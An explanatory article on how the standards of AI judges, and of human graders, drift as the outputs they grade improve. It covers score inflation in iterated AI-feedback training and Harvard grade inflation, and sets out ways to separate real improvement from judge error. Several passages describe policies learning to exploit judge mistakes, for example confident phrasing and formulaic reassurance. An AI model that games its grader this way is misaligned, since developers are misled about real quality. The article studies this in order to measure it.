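# How AI judges' standards shift as the models they grade improve

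## What does it mean for a judge's standard to shift?

A language model can learn from grades. A program can grade arithmetic by checking the answer, but a clear summary or a tactful reply has no answer key, so developers often have a second language model grade these tasks. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades its outputs is called the judge. In iterated AI feedback, the judge grades a batch of outputs, developers train the policy on those grades, and the cycle repeats with the trained policy's new outputs. Average grades tend to rise because the policy is trained to raise them. How much of that rise reflects real improvement depends on whether a 7 in the tenth round means the same thing as a 7 in the first.

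### Once round the loop

Suppose a policy is being trained to summarise forum posts. In each round, it receives a few hundred posts and writes several summaries of each. The judge sees each summary with its post and grades it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, then makes the high-graded summaries more probable and the low-graded ones less so. The adjusted policy starts the next round with a new batch of posts. A summary's true quality affects training only through its grade, so if the judge overrates confident phrasing, the algorithm will reinforce it just as it reinforces accuracy.

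The loop grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human comparisons about harmlessness with a language model's, based on 16 short principles, and proposed repeating the process with fresh AI feedback as the policy changed. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI feedback to those of a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant.

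The practice has since spread to large production models. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe something like written grading criteria in their training or data pipelines, though often without much detail.

### What a grade consists of

A pointwise score is a grade for one output on an absolute scale. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate each output from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than using the number it printed. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 therefore gives a 7.5. No external standard defines a 7. Its meaning depends on the judge's training and any description of the scale in the prompt.

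A pairwise comparison is a verdict on which of two outputs is better. *SCAN* (2025), a method for evaluating language models, cites earlier studies in which pairwise verdicts were usually more reliable than pointwise scores, but it avoids pairwise comparisons because their number grows with the square of the number of models. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, question that reliability. They rewrote answers that a judge had ranked below a rival to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those implied by pointwise scores. Given pairs of equal quality, four judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons but assigned identical pointwise scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

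Forcing a judge to choose between two answers seems to make it pick a winner even when they differ very little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of competing answers differed by 0.19 on a ten-point scale, yet the model still picked winners, often a different one when asked again. This matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because a policy can learn to produce whatever irrelevant feature decides the comparison. Pointwise scores have a different weakness, since the meaning of a score can shift over many rounds. Pairwise verdicts give no score to track across rounds unless one of the two outputs stays the same.

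Either kind of grade can rest on a rubric, the written criteria by which a judge grades. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics for one overall judgement, rubrics for scoring several dimensions separately, and "atomic" rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual way to turn yes-or-no verdicts into one score, which is to add up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divide by the sum of all the positive weights. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two scores 0.8. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, so that meeting it lowers the score. The judge still has to decide whether a given explanation counts as "clear", so its standard can shift even when the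 rubric's wording stays the same.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is a judge that developers train on preference data to return a single number. In *Constitutional AI*, for instance, a language model compared 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness. Developers trained a reward model on those comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores to train the policy.

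Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a grader prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

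The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so preference data cannot determine where zero lies. Since both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, the added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3.4 therefore means nothing on its own. If a developer retrains the reward model between rounds and the average reward rises from 2.1 to 3.4, some or all of the increase may come from a new zero point. The developer has to align the two models' scores on the same outputs before comparing their averages.

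### Three ways to run the judge

In the simplest arrangement, the judge's weights, prompt and the rest of its context stay fixed, so the same output always gets the same grade, apart from random variation. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup like this, in which training updates only the policy, while the judge model and a small classifier on top of it stay frozen.

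A frozen judge can still become less accurate because the outputs it grades change. Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" when it was trained on the early policy's outputs and must now grade outputs unlike any in its training data. They suggest either retraining the reward model periodically on the latest outputs or replacing it with a general-purpose language model that scores outputs directly, which is why they used the 1-to-10 ratings. Direct scoring avoids the outdated training set, but the general-purpose model may grade excellent answers less accurately than mediocre ones.

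A judge's context can also change while its weights stay the same. A developer might include last round's draft and score in the prompt, or run all the grading in one long conversation. The same output can then receive different grades in rounds one and five because the text around it is different.

In the remaining arrangement, training changes the judge itself. This happens when a reward model is periodically retrained, and in self-rewarding training, where one model serves as both policy and judge. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy's weights as the judge. The policy writes a group of reasoning paths for each question, and the judge compares them in pairs. Each path's score is its average result against the others, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the verdict on a pair does not depend on the order of presentation,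 the group's average is always 0.5, because one path's win is another's loss. The average therefore cannot inflate, but it also cannot show progress, which the method has to measure through its separate reward for the final outcome.

Developers may not know when their judge has changed. Many judges run on another company's servers, and Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the provider may update the model or its scoring prompt without notice. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons rose from 46% to 62% when they replaced a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters with one that had 4 billion. But newer judges are not always better. Successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model brought no reliable gain on any of their datasets, and the latest release still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts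 when the two answers swapped places.

### Splitting a rise in the score

Drift is any change over time in how a judge's scores relate to true quality. Inflation is drift in which scores rise more than quality does.

Saturation means that scores bunch at the top of the scale and no longer distinguish between outputs. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes this for yes-or-no criteria, where the policy can learn nothing more from a criterion once every output meets it. Saturation can happen without inflation, just as students who have all mastered the material will correctly get full marks on an easy test.

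A rise in the average score between two rounds can have up to three parts. The first is real improvement. The second is growing judge error, where an unchanged judge makes more or larger mistakes on the newer outputs. In an early example from *Constitutional AI*, policies trained too much against the same reward model began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts. The third is judge change, where a change to the judge, its prompt or its context gives the same output a different score.

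To measure the parts, a developer needs the old judge's scores for both sets of outputs, the new judge's scores for the new outputs, and outside labels for both sets, meaning grades from a source that the training loop does not influence. In the example below, the outside labels come from human raters who don't know which round an output comes from or how the judge scored it. All the numbers are averages on a ten-point scale.

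| | Old judge | New judge | Blind humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 6.0 | | 6.0 |
| New outputs | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

The developer's chart shows a rise from 6.0 to 7.8, or 1.8 points.

- Real improvement is the rise in the human ratings, from 6.0 to 6.5, which is 0.5.
- Growing judge error is the increase in the old judge's overrating. It matched the humans on the old outputs and exceeds them by 0.5 on the new ones, which makes 0.5.
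- Judge change is the gap between the two judges on the same new outputs, 7.8 minus 7.0, which is 0.8.

Less than a third of the rise is improvement, and the other 1.3 points are inflation. If the old judge had been too generous by another 0.4 points on both sets, the growing error would be the same, because a constant offset cancels. The parts can also have opposite signs. If the new judge were 0.8 points harsher than the old one instead of 0.8 more lenient, the chart would show 6.0 followed by 6.2, and the developer might conclude that the round had achieved almost nothing.

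Suppose the empty cell, the new judge's score for the old outputs, is 6.3. Judge change measured on those outputs is then only 0.3. The new judge overrates the old outputs by 0.3 and the new ones by 1.3, so growing judge error is 1.0, and the total is still 1.8. This calculation and the earlier one are both correct, because a new judge need not change every output's score by the same amount. A figure for judge change is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states which outputs it was measured on.

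### Two meanings of "drift"

Researchers use "judge drift" to mean two different things. Li uses it for a change in the judge, such as a new model version. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use it in *PromptOps* for a fixed judge that agrees less with human graders because the cases it grades have changed. Two teams could therefore both report that they found no judge drift after testing for different things.

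To detect judge change, a developer stores some outputs and has the current judge grade them again. The outputs are identical, so any difference in their grades beyond random variation comes from the judge. Li does this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with frozen human labels, and shows that changes in the system under evaluation cannot affect the result. The test therefore cannot detect growing judge error, because a frozen judge will give the stored outputs the same grades in every round, however badly it overrates the new ones.

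A developer can detect growing judge error only by comparing the judge's scores with outside labels for the newest outputs, and has to collect new labels as the policy changes. A second AI judge would be cheaper than human raters, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that AI evaluators can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. Human ratings are therefore the usual reference for open-ended tasks. The split above assumes that the human raters' standard stayed fixed. If they had become more lenient between the rounds, part of the 0.5 points of "real improvement" would also be drift.

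## How do human graders' standards move over time?

Universities and examination boards have kept records of grades for decades, and a few researchers have used them to distinguish improvements in students' work from more lenient grading. Graders' standards drift in both directions. University teachers have become more lenient, trained essay raters shift slightly in either direction, and volunteers in laboratory experiments often get stricter when bad cases become rare.

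### Rising grades at Harvard

A's made up 24% of the grades Harvard College awarded in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, a report by the college's dean of undergraduate education (Claybaugh, 2025). In most courses, grades rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped during the year of remote teaching, and then leveled off.

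Claybaugh separates compression from inflation. Compression is the bunching of grades at the top of the scale, which in an AI judge would be saturation. Members of prize committees told her office that they struggle to choose between students with identical averages and read confidential letters to find out who stood out. Compression is visible from the grades alone, but inflation depends on whether 60.2% of the work really was of "exceptional quality", the college's definition of an A.

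The teachers' own accounts suggest that it wasn't. About half of those who answered her office's survey said they could not award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. The survey went to directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses, so the respondents were not a random sample, but they were describing their own grading. Many of their reasons concerned how giving low grades would affect them. A tough grader loses students to a lenient one, and a department with fewer students may get fewer posts. Junior teachers also fear that unhappy students will write bad evaluations and damage their careers.

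That last fear may be exaggerated, since Harvard's own analysis found that grades only weakly predict a teacher's evaluation scores. But teachers who believe that low grades are dangerous will avoid giving them whether or not they are right. The college added to the pressure by urging teachers for about a decade to remember that many students were struggling. Many teachers responded by relaxing requirements and raising grades.

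In the autumn term of 2025, when Claybaugh's report came out, the share of A's fell to 53.4%. Students' work is very unlikely to have worsened that much since the previous academic year, so most of the fall probably came from the graders, who had just learned that their colleagues and dean were paying attention to grades.

### What a cap on A's can restore

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to cap A's, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. From autumn 2027, a teacher may give A's to up to 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four students. That allows six A's in a seminar of ten and 34 in a lecture of 150. The cap does not cover A-minuses. Supporters expect A's to fall from about two-thirds of letter grades in spring 2025 to about a third. In a separate vote, the faculty replaced grade averages with an internal percentile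 ranking for deciding honours and prizes.

The cap should restore some of the ranking that grade compression removed. At least in large courses, someone reading a transcript will again be able to tell that a student with an A did better than most of the class.

The cap can't restore a fixed standard. Suppose teaching in the 150-student course improves so much that 60 students produce work that would have earned an A in 2010. Only 34 of them can get one. In a weak year the teacher may still give out 34, because the cap sets no minimum quality for an A. The meaning of an A also depends on class size, since up to 60% of the small seminar can earn one but only 23% of the large lecture course. Like AudioRSI's pairwise scores, grades that depend on rank can't show whether the whole group has improved.

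Caps have also been hard to keep. Claybaugh recounts that Princeton and Wellesley limited the number of A's and that both faculties voted to lift the limits within ten years. Milder measures did little. Yale circulated data on grades to its teachers, and grades stayed high. Cornell printed each course's median grade on transcripts, hoping students would take harder courses. In their work on college completion, Denning and co-authors cite a study which found that publishing the averages led students to enrol in courses that had given higher grades in the past.

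### Did the students simply get better?

Harvard's figures alone can't rule this out. Students reported working 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 hours in spring 2015, so some of the increase in A's may reflect more work. But teachers in reading-heavy subjects told Claybaugh's office that they had cut readings and replaced novels with short stories. To settle the question, someone would need to ask today's graders to grade essays from 2005, or find courses where grades rose while the exam stayed the same.

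Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) found such courses while researching a different question, *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* They compared two national surveys that followed Americans due to finish high school in 1992 and in 2004. The share of college entrants who graduated rose from 48.7% to 52.5%. Average first-year grades also rose, from 2.44 to 2.65 on a scale where a B is worth 3 points and an A 4. Yet the later students had entered college with slightly lower math scores.

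The researchers then examined records from nine large public universities, where first-year grade averages rose by 0.019 points with each entering class between 1990 and 2000. Among students with the same admission test scores, home area, major and first-semester courses, averages still rose by 0.014 points a year. Better preparation and easier course choices, as far as the records captured them, therefore explained only about a quarter of the rise.

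Later students might have learned more in college even if they arrived equally prepared, so the researchers also measured learning. They used data from a public liberal arts college where first-year students take common final exams in their required courses. In two of the science courses, 9 of the 12 finals given between 2001 and 2012 were identical to a final from another year, and machines or teams of teachers marked them. Students with the same score on the same exam earned between 0.053 and 0.060 more grade points for each later year of entry. At that pace, the rise from the first group of students to the last would be roughly 0.6 points, more than half the distance from a B to an A. Across all first-year courses, where the finals were comparable but not always identical, the rise was 0.021 points a year.

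The final exam counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade, so some of the rise in grades could be deserved if students' homework or laboratory reports improved without any effect on their exam scores. Denning and colleagues think relaxed standards are more likely, partly because other research shows American students spending less time studying over the decades. If students had passed old exam papers around, the result would be stronger, because a later student with a given score would have known less than an earlier one and still received a higher grade.

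This is the clearest evidence here on grade inflation, but the identical exams come from two courses at one college. Denning and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagreed about whether grades had inflated at all. Their study is good evidence that graders can become more lenient while students' measured knowledge stays the same, but it doesn't show how much of the rise at Harvard happened that way.

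Grade inflation had practical effects because colleges kept using fixed thresholds. Many put students on probation or dismiss them if their average falls below about 2.0, and as grades rose, more students cleared that line. The researchers calculated that the change in first-year grades could account for 95% of the rise in graduation rates, although they don't present this as a proven causal effect. Similarly, if a developer kept every output that scored at least 7 for AI training while the judge grew more generous, worse outputs would pass.

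### Trained essay raters

University teachers set their own standards and have reasons to be generous, but raters who mark essays for large examinations don't know the students, gain nothing from a high score, and have employers who check their work. Their standards drift mainly through changes in severity, meaning how harshly they mark. Two raters can rank essays in the same order but differ in severity if one gives every essay a point less than the other does.

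Examination boards also use anchor sets to detect such changes. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes one for an Advanced Placement examination, which American high-school students take for college credit. Before the marking began, a panel of very experienced raters chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores. The organisers gave copies of these essays to the raters during the marking and recorded when each rater started and finished each packet.

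In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed the 2002 examination in the same subject, using a statistical model that separates raters' behaviour from essay quality. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as the marking went on. Others changed how they used the scale, for instance by giving a particular score more often. Neither result shows a general shift towards leniency.

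Other studies have found movement in one direction, but the direction varies between studies. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) divided the marking of an essay examination into five periods and found that raters drifted towards the mean. That would make harsh and lenient raters more alike without necessarily changing the average score. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of practical examinations in medicine, examiners scored the same filmed performances 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence rather than early. Earlier research on such examinations found that scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

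The largest of these studies, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022), found almost no change across raters as a group. It examined the scoring of short written answers in an American school test. The scoring system mixed in answers that experts had already scored, which raters couldn't easily tell from the ordinary ones. The 1,329 raters gave these pre-scored answers 644,670 scores on a scale from 0 to 2. On average, they were off by one point on about one answer in seven, and this error rate barely changed from a rater's first day on a question to the last. Individual raters varied from day to day, but these changes cancelled out across the group.

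Palermo measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the result is better evidence of steady accuracy than of steady severity. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, describes a study of severity itself across three annual rounds of a test programme, from 2016 to 2018. Marking in mathematics stayed fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. For essays, they became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final result by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company's own researchers did the study, but the published design is sound because it used experts' scores as the reference in every year.

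Over longer periods, who does the grading seems to matter a good deal. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted their severity and consistency in the next. The group became steadier when the same people returned and less steady when many newcomers joined at once. A developer who hires a new pool of raters for each round of outside labels could therefore see the average rating change for reasons unrelated to the policy.

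The raters in Palermo's study learned a rubric, studied example answers for each score and had to pass a qualifying test. Supervisors then watched their results on the hidden answers and corrected those who strayed. Because of this constant training and supervision, the small drifts don't show that trained people naturally hold their standards. Harvard's teachers had far less of both, and they also had reasons to be lenient, so we can't tell from comparing the two groups which of those differences mattered more.

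### When bad cases become rare

An improving policy produces fewer bad outputs. That alone may change how people grade, even if nobody rewards them for leniency or severity. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Prevalence-induced concept change means that people's idea of a category widens when examples of it become less common.

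In the first of seven experiments, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6%, while for the other it stayed at 50%. The group with the steady share judged the dots in the last 200 trials much as they had in the first 200. The other group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change was largest for colours in the middle of the range, where it was less clear whether a dot was blue or purple.

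The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to judge each colour the same way throughout and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. Both groups still shifted. The bonus seems to have helped somewhat, since the estimated gap from the steady group was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus than with neither. The instruction alone didn't reduce the gap. When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

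Two further experiments used categories closer to those in real grading. In one, students judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. Once threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder faces as threatening. In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. After unethical proposals became less common, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

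A rater who behaved like this would become stricter as a policy improved, which is the opposite of inflation. Suppose half of a policy's answers contain a serious error in the first round and only 6% do in the tenth. With a fixed standard, the rejection rate would fall from 50% to 6%. But if by the tenth round the raters also rejected clumsy answers that they would once have accepted, and these made up another 14% of the total, the rejection rate would be 20% and the developer would underestimate the improvement.

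The direction in which people's standards shift depends on whether they find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, with the share of blue dots falling from 50% to 10%. Each of the 51 participants they analysed did the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue became rare, participants called more of the dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, and fewer when they did get it.

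Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Someone without feedback may notice that they keep answering "not blue", suspect that they are missing some, and say "blue" more often to compensate. Someone with feedback sees that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, and becomes more cautious about saying "blue". The second pattern also appears in simulated airport screening, where people miss more weapons when weapons are rare. In both conditions, people's ability to distinguish the colours hardly changed, but the point at which they started to say "blue" moved. If the same holds for grading, a rater could still rank outputs well while their pass mark shifts.

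A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, produced the same reversal. But people who had first done the task with feedback kept their cautious standard after the feedback stopped, and did not widen the category. Training raters on answers with known scores may therefore have a lasting effect on how they judge rare cases.

It isn't clear how much of this happens in ordinary grading. Most of the experiments used single colours or shapes, quick answers and small groups of participants. In the medical examination study, examiners became harsher over time, but the researchers found no sign that the quality of other performances affected their scores. At Harvard, teachers became more generous as A's became more common and low grades rarer. If the rarity of low grades made them stricter, incentives and changing beliefs about grading must have had a larger effect in the other direction.

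### Changing the criteria while grading

People also change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar and co-authors (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who build products with language models. The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which proposed criteria for checking a model's outputs, had the user grade some of them, and searched for automatic checks that agreed with the user's grades. Grading the outputs led participants to revise the criteria, although EvalGen was designed for users to settle on criteria first and then apply them.

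The researchers named this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out what their criteria are by grading. Some of the criteria depended on the particular outputs participants had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand. For example, a person reviewing summaries may not think to forbid invented quotations until one turns up. Adding that rule improves the rubric, but grades from before and after the change are not comparable unless the person regrades the earlier summaries.

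The study had only nine participants and didn't have them regrade a fixed set of outputs months later, so it can't show how common criteria drift is or whether it usually makes people stricter. The invented quotation suggests that people become stricter, because they notice new faults as they read. Harvard's history suggests that revising criteria can also make grading more lenient. Claybaugh describes teachers who replaced exams with frequent small assignments and creative projects, and found that they were rewarding effort more than mastery. A few gave A's to everyone who completed the work. Nearly all the students in her office's survey talked about fair grades in terms of effort, and only one mentioned skill or mastery. Some of what looks like a lower standard at Harvard is therefore a different standard, under which an A is the correct grade for hard work.

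Grade inflation can be hard to define when the grading criteria change. If a teacher in 2005 graded an essay's argument and a teacher in 2025 grades the effort behind it, both may apply their criteria faithfully. An A from the second teacher is inflated only to a reader who still thinks it measures the argument. AI developers face the same difficulty when they change a rubric from "accurate" to "helpful" halfway through training and keep plotting the scores on one chart.

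### Which causes could affect an AI judge?

Students can pressure teachers to grade leniently, since low scores can reduce enrolments and lead to complaints to the dean. An AI judge whose weights, prompt and context stay fixed isn't subject to these career pressures, but training has a similar effect because it pushes the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. A teacher who gives in to pressure is an example of judge change, whereas the frozen judge stays the same while its error grows.

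Incentives can still affect an AI judge through the people who run it. A developer who has to show progress has a reason to keep the judge or prompt that makes the results look better, much as a department has a reason to tolerate easy courses. If training updates the judge as well as the model it grades, the judge's own reward could also favour generous grades.

A judge that sees each output in a fresh prompt has no memory of recent cases. It can't tell that bad outputs have become rare, so the widening that Levari and colleagues observed can't occur. The judge loses this protection if the developer grades many outputs in one conversation or shows it earlier drafts and scores.

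Retraining can also convey how common bad outputs are. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) tested a very small neural network for *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories, first with equal shares of each and then with one category reduced to 10% of the examples. On a similarly unbalanced test set, the network recognised nearly all of the common cases but only 61% of the rare ones. It leaned towards the common category, the opposite of what Levari's students did.

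The network learned from labelled examples, so it is more like the people in Lyu's experiments who received feedback. A reward model that developers retrain on a policy's latest outputs also learns from labelled examples. If few of those outputs are bad, the reward model could start to miss them and become more lenient. This is only a possibility, because a network with a single hidden unit is a poor stand-in for a large language model, and many reward models learn from comparisons instead of categories.

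Revised criteria affect an AI judge only when someone changes its instructions or retrains it. A frozen judge that encounters its first invented quotation can't add a rule to its rubric for the next output, but a developer who reads the quotation can, and will often have good reason to. Adding the rule is a judge change, even though the model's weights stay the same.

Human raters who supply the outside labels are subject to all of these influences. They may want to please the company that pays them, they see fewer bad outputs as the policy improves, and they discover new faults as they read. Hiding the round number prevents them from favouring the newest outputs on purpose, but their standard can still change from one month to the next. To check for that, a developer can mix some outputs from earlier rounds, with known scores, into each new batch, as the examination boards do.

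## Does an unchanged judge stay accurate as outputs improve?

A frozen judge grades the same output the same way in every round, but its accuracy can still change because the outputs do. As any model improves, its answers may differ less from one another and its mistakes may become harder to spot. Using the judge's own scores to select outputs or train the model adds another problem, because it favours whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it overrates.

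### How much of a high score is error

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an output's true quality $Q$ and an error $E$ that has nothing to do with quality. The judge scores several answers to the same prompt, and one comes out 2 points above the average. Some of that lead reflects quality and some is luck. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the expected share of the lead that is error is

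$$\frac{\text{Var}(E)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

where the variance measures how widely the values spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the equivalent formula for the share that is quality. With both variances at 1, half of the lead is error, so the answer is on average only 1 point better than the others.

Now suppose that by round ten the answers are all good and more alike, so the variance of quality has fallen to 0.25. The variance of the error is still 1, because the judge has not changed. The error share is now 1 divided by 1.25, or 80%, and a 2-point lead in score corresponds, on average, to only 0.4 points of quality. Of two answers picked at random, the higher-scoring one is truly better 75% of the time in round one and about 65% of the time in round ten, so the judge looks less accurate even though its errors are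 no larger.

This effect occurs because the answers became more alike in quality, not because they improved. If training had raised every answer by the same 3 points, the error share would have stayed at 50%.

Choosing outputs by their scores adds another effect. Suppose the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of eight answers to each prompt.

| | Round one | Round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 1 | 0.25 |
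| Chosen answer's lead in score | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Chosen answer's lead in quality | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Overrating of the chosen answer | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The judge's errors average zero across all eight answers, so a developer who checked a random sample would find no bias toward high or low scores. But the judge overrates the answers the developer keeps, and by round ten most of their apparent advantage comes from scoring error.

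The effect on the policy depends on where the judge's errors come from. If the judge's scores vary at random when it grades the same answer twice, training slows down, but the average score does not inflate because the policy can't learn to reproduce a lucky score. Scores inflate only if the policy can learn to trigger the errors, for example by using confident phrasing that the judge overrates.

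### Judges that learned from weaker outputs

The calculation assumed that the judge's errors stay the same size as outputs improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They used 40,000 difficult mathematics problems with known answers and sorted language models into two groups. The weaker, mostly older models solved about 25% of the problems at the first attempt, and the stronger ones about 45%. The researchers then paired correct and incorrect solutions from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one in each pair.

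The judges were built from three base models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. Each base model was trained in three ways: to imitate correct verdicts and explanations from GPT-4o, to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and with both methods combined. A verdict counted as right only if the judge picked the correct solution in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

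Singh and colleagues define future-proofing for a judge trained on weaker models' outputs as its accuracy on stronger models' outputs minus its accuracy on weaker ones. A negative number means that the judge does worse as outputs improve. They define backward compatibility as the accuracy of a judge trained on stronger outputs minus that of a judge trained on weaker ones, with both tested on the weaker outputs.

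| | Accuracy on weaker outputs | Accuracy on stronger outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weaker outputs | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on stronger outputs | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge's future-proofing is −6.2 points (65.2 minus 71.4), and its backward compatibility is −2.9 points (68.5 minus 71.4). Retraining on stronger outputs improved results on those outputs by 5.9 points.

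All nine combinations of base model and recipe had negative future-proofing, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining helped in all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain came from one of the smaller judges with the combined recipe. Backward compatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a retrained judge could usually replace the old one with little loss.

Outdated training data doesn't seem to explain the whole loss, because the untrained base models also did worse on the stronger outputs, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. One reason may be that each model's set included only problems it had solved in some attempts and failed in others. A stronger model solves more of the easy problems every time, so the problems left in its set may be harder. But eight of the nine judges trained on stronger outputs were more accurate on those than on weaker ones, which suggests that the stronger outputs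 weren't beyond the judges' ability and that much of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

Accuracy also fell on new problems. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on stronger outputs with the combined recipe scored 81.3% on new solutions to problems from its training data, but 71.1% on problems it had never seen. If a developer gives a policy new prompts as it improves, the judge may lose more accuracy from the new prompts than from the better answers.

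These losses are a few points, in a field where every answer is right or wrong. A judge that loses 6 points of accuracy still gives a useful training signal. The study is also weak evidence about inflation, because a judge that picks the wrong solution more often has not necessarily become more generous.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of growing generosity. In the study, 39 models wrote free-text answers to exam-style questions from 14 subjects. Nine judges then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. For comparison, a panel of five language models that could see the correct answers marked the same responses by majority vote.

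Most of the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they passed too many wrong answers. The smallest Llama judge was lenient with every model. Qwen2.5-72B caught many of the weaker models' mistakes, but its error grew when it graded stronger models, and it became about as lenient as the small Llama judge.

Inflation of this kind, where the pass rate rises faster than quality, requires the judge to get worse at catching mistakes as they become rarer. Suppose a policy gets 40% of its answers right, and the judge passes all of those and a fifth of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of 52%. If the policy improves to 60% right and the judge still passes a fifth of the wrong answers, the pass rate is 68%. It has risen by 16 points while quality has risen by 20, because there are fewer wrong answers to overrate. But if the remaining mistakes are more convincing and the judge passes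 half of them, the pass rate reaches 80%, a rise of 28 points.

Goel and colleagues think that it does so partly because stronger models resemble the judge more. When a judge and a policy share a false belief, the policy writes it down and the judge marks it correct. To measure resemblance, the researchers looked at how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

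If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they agree 9 points more than chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for how confident the models are, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

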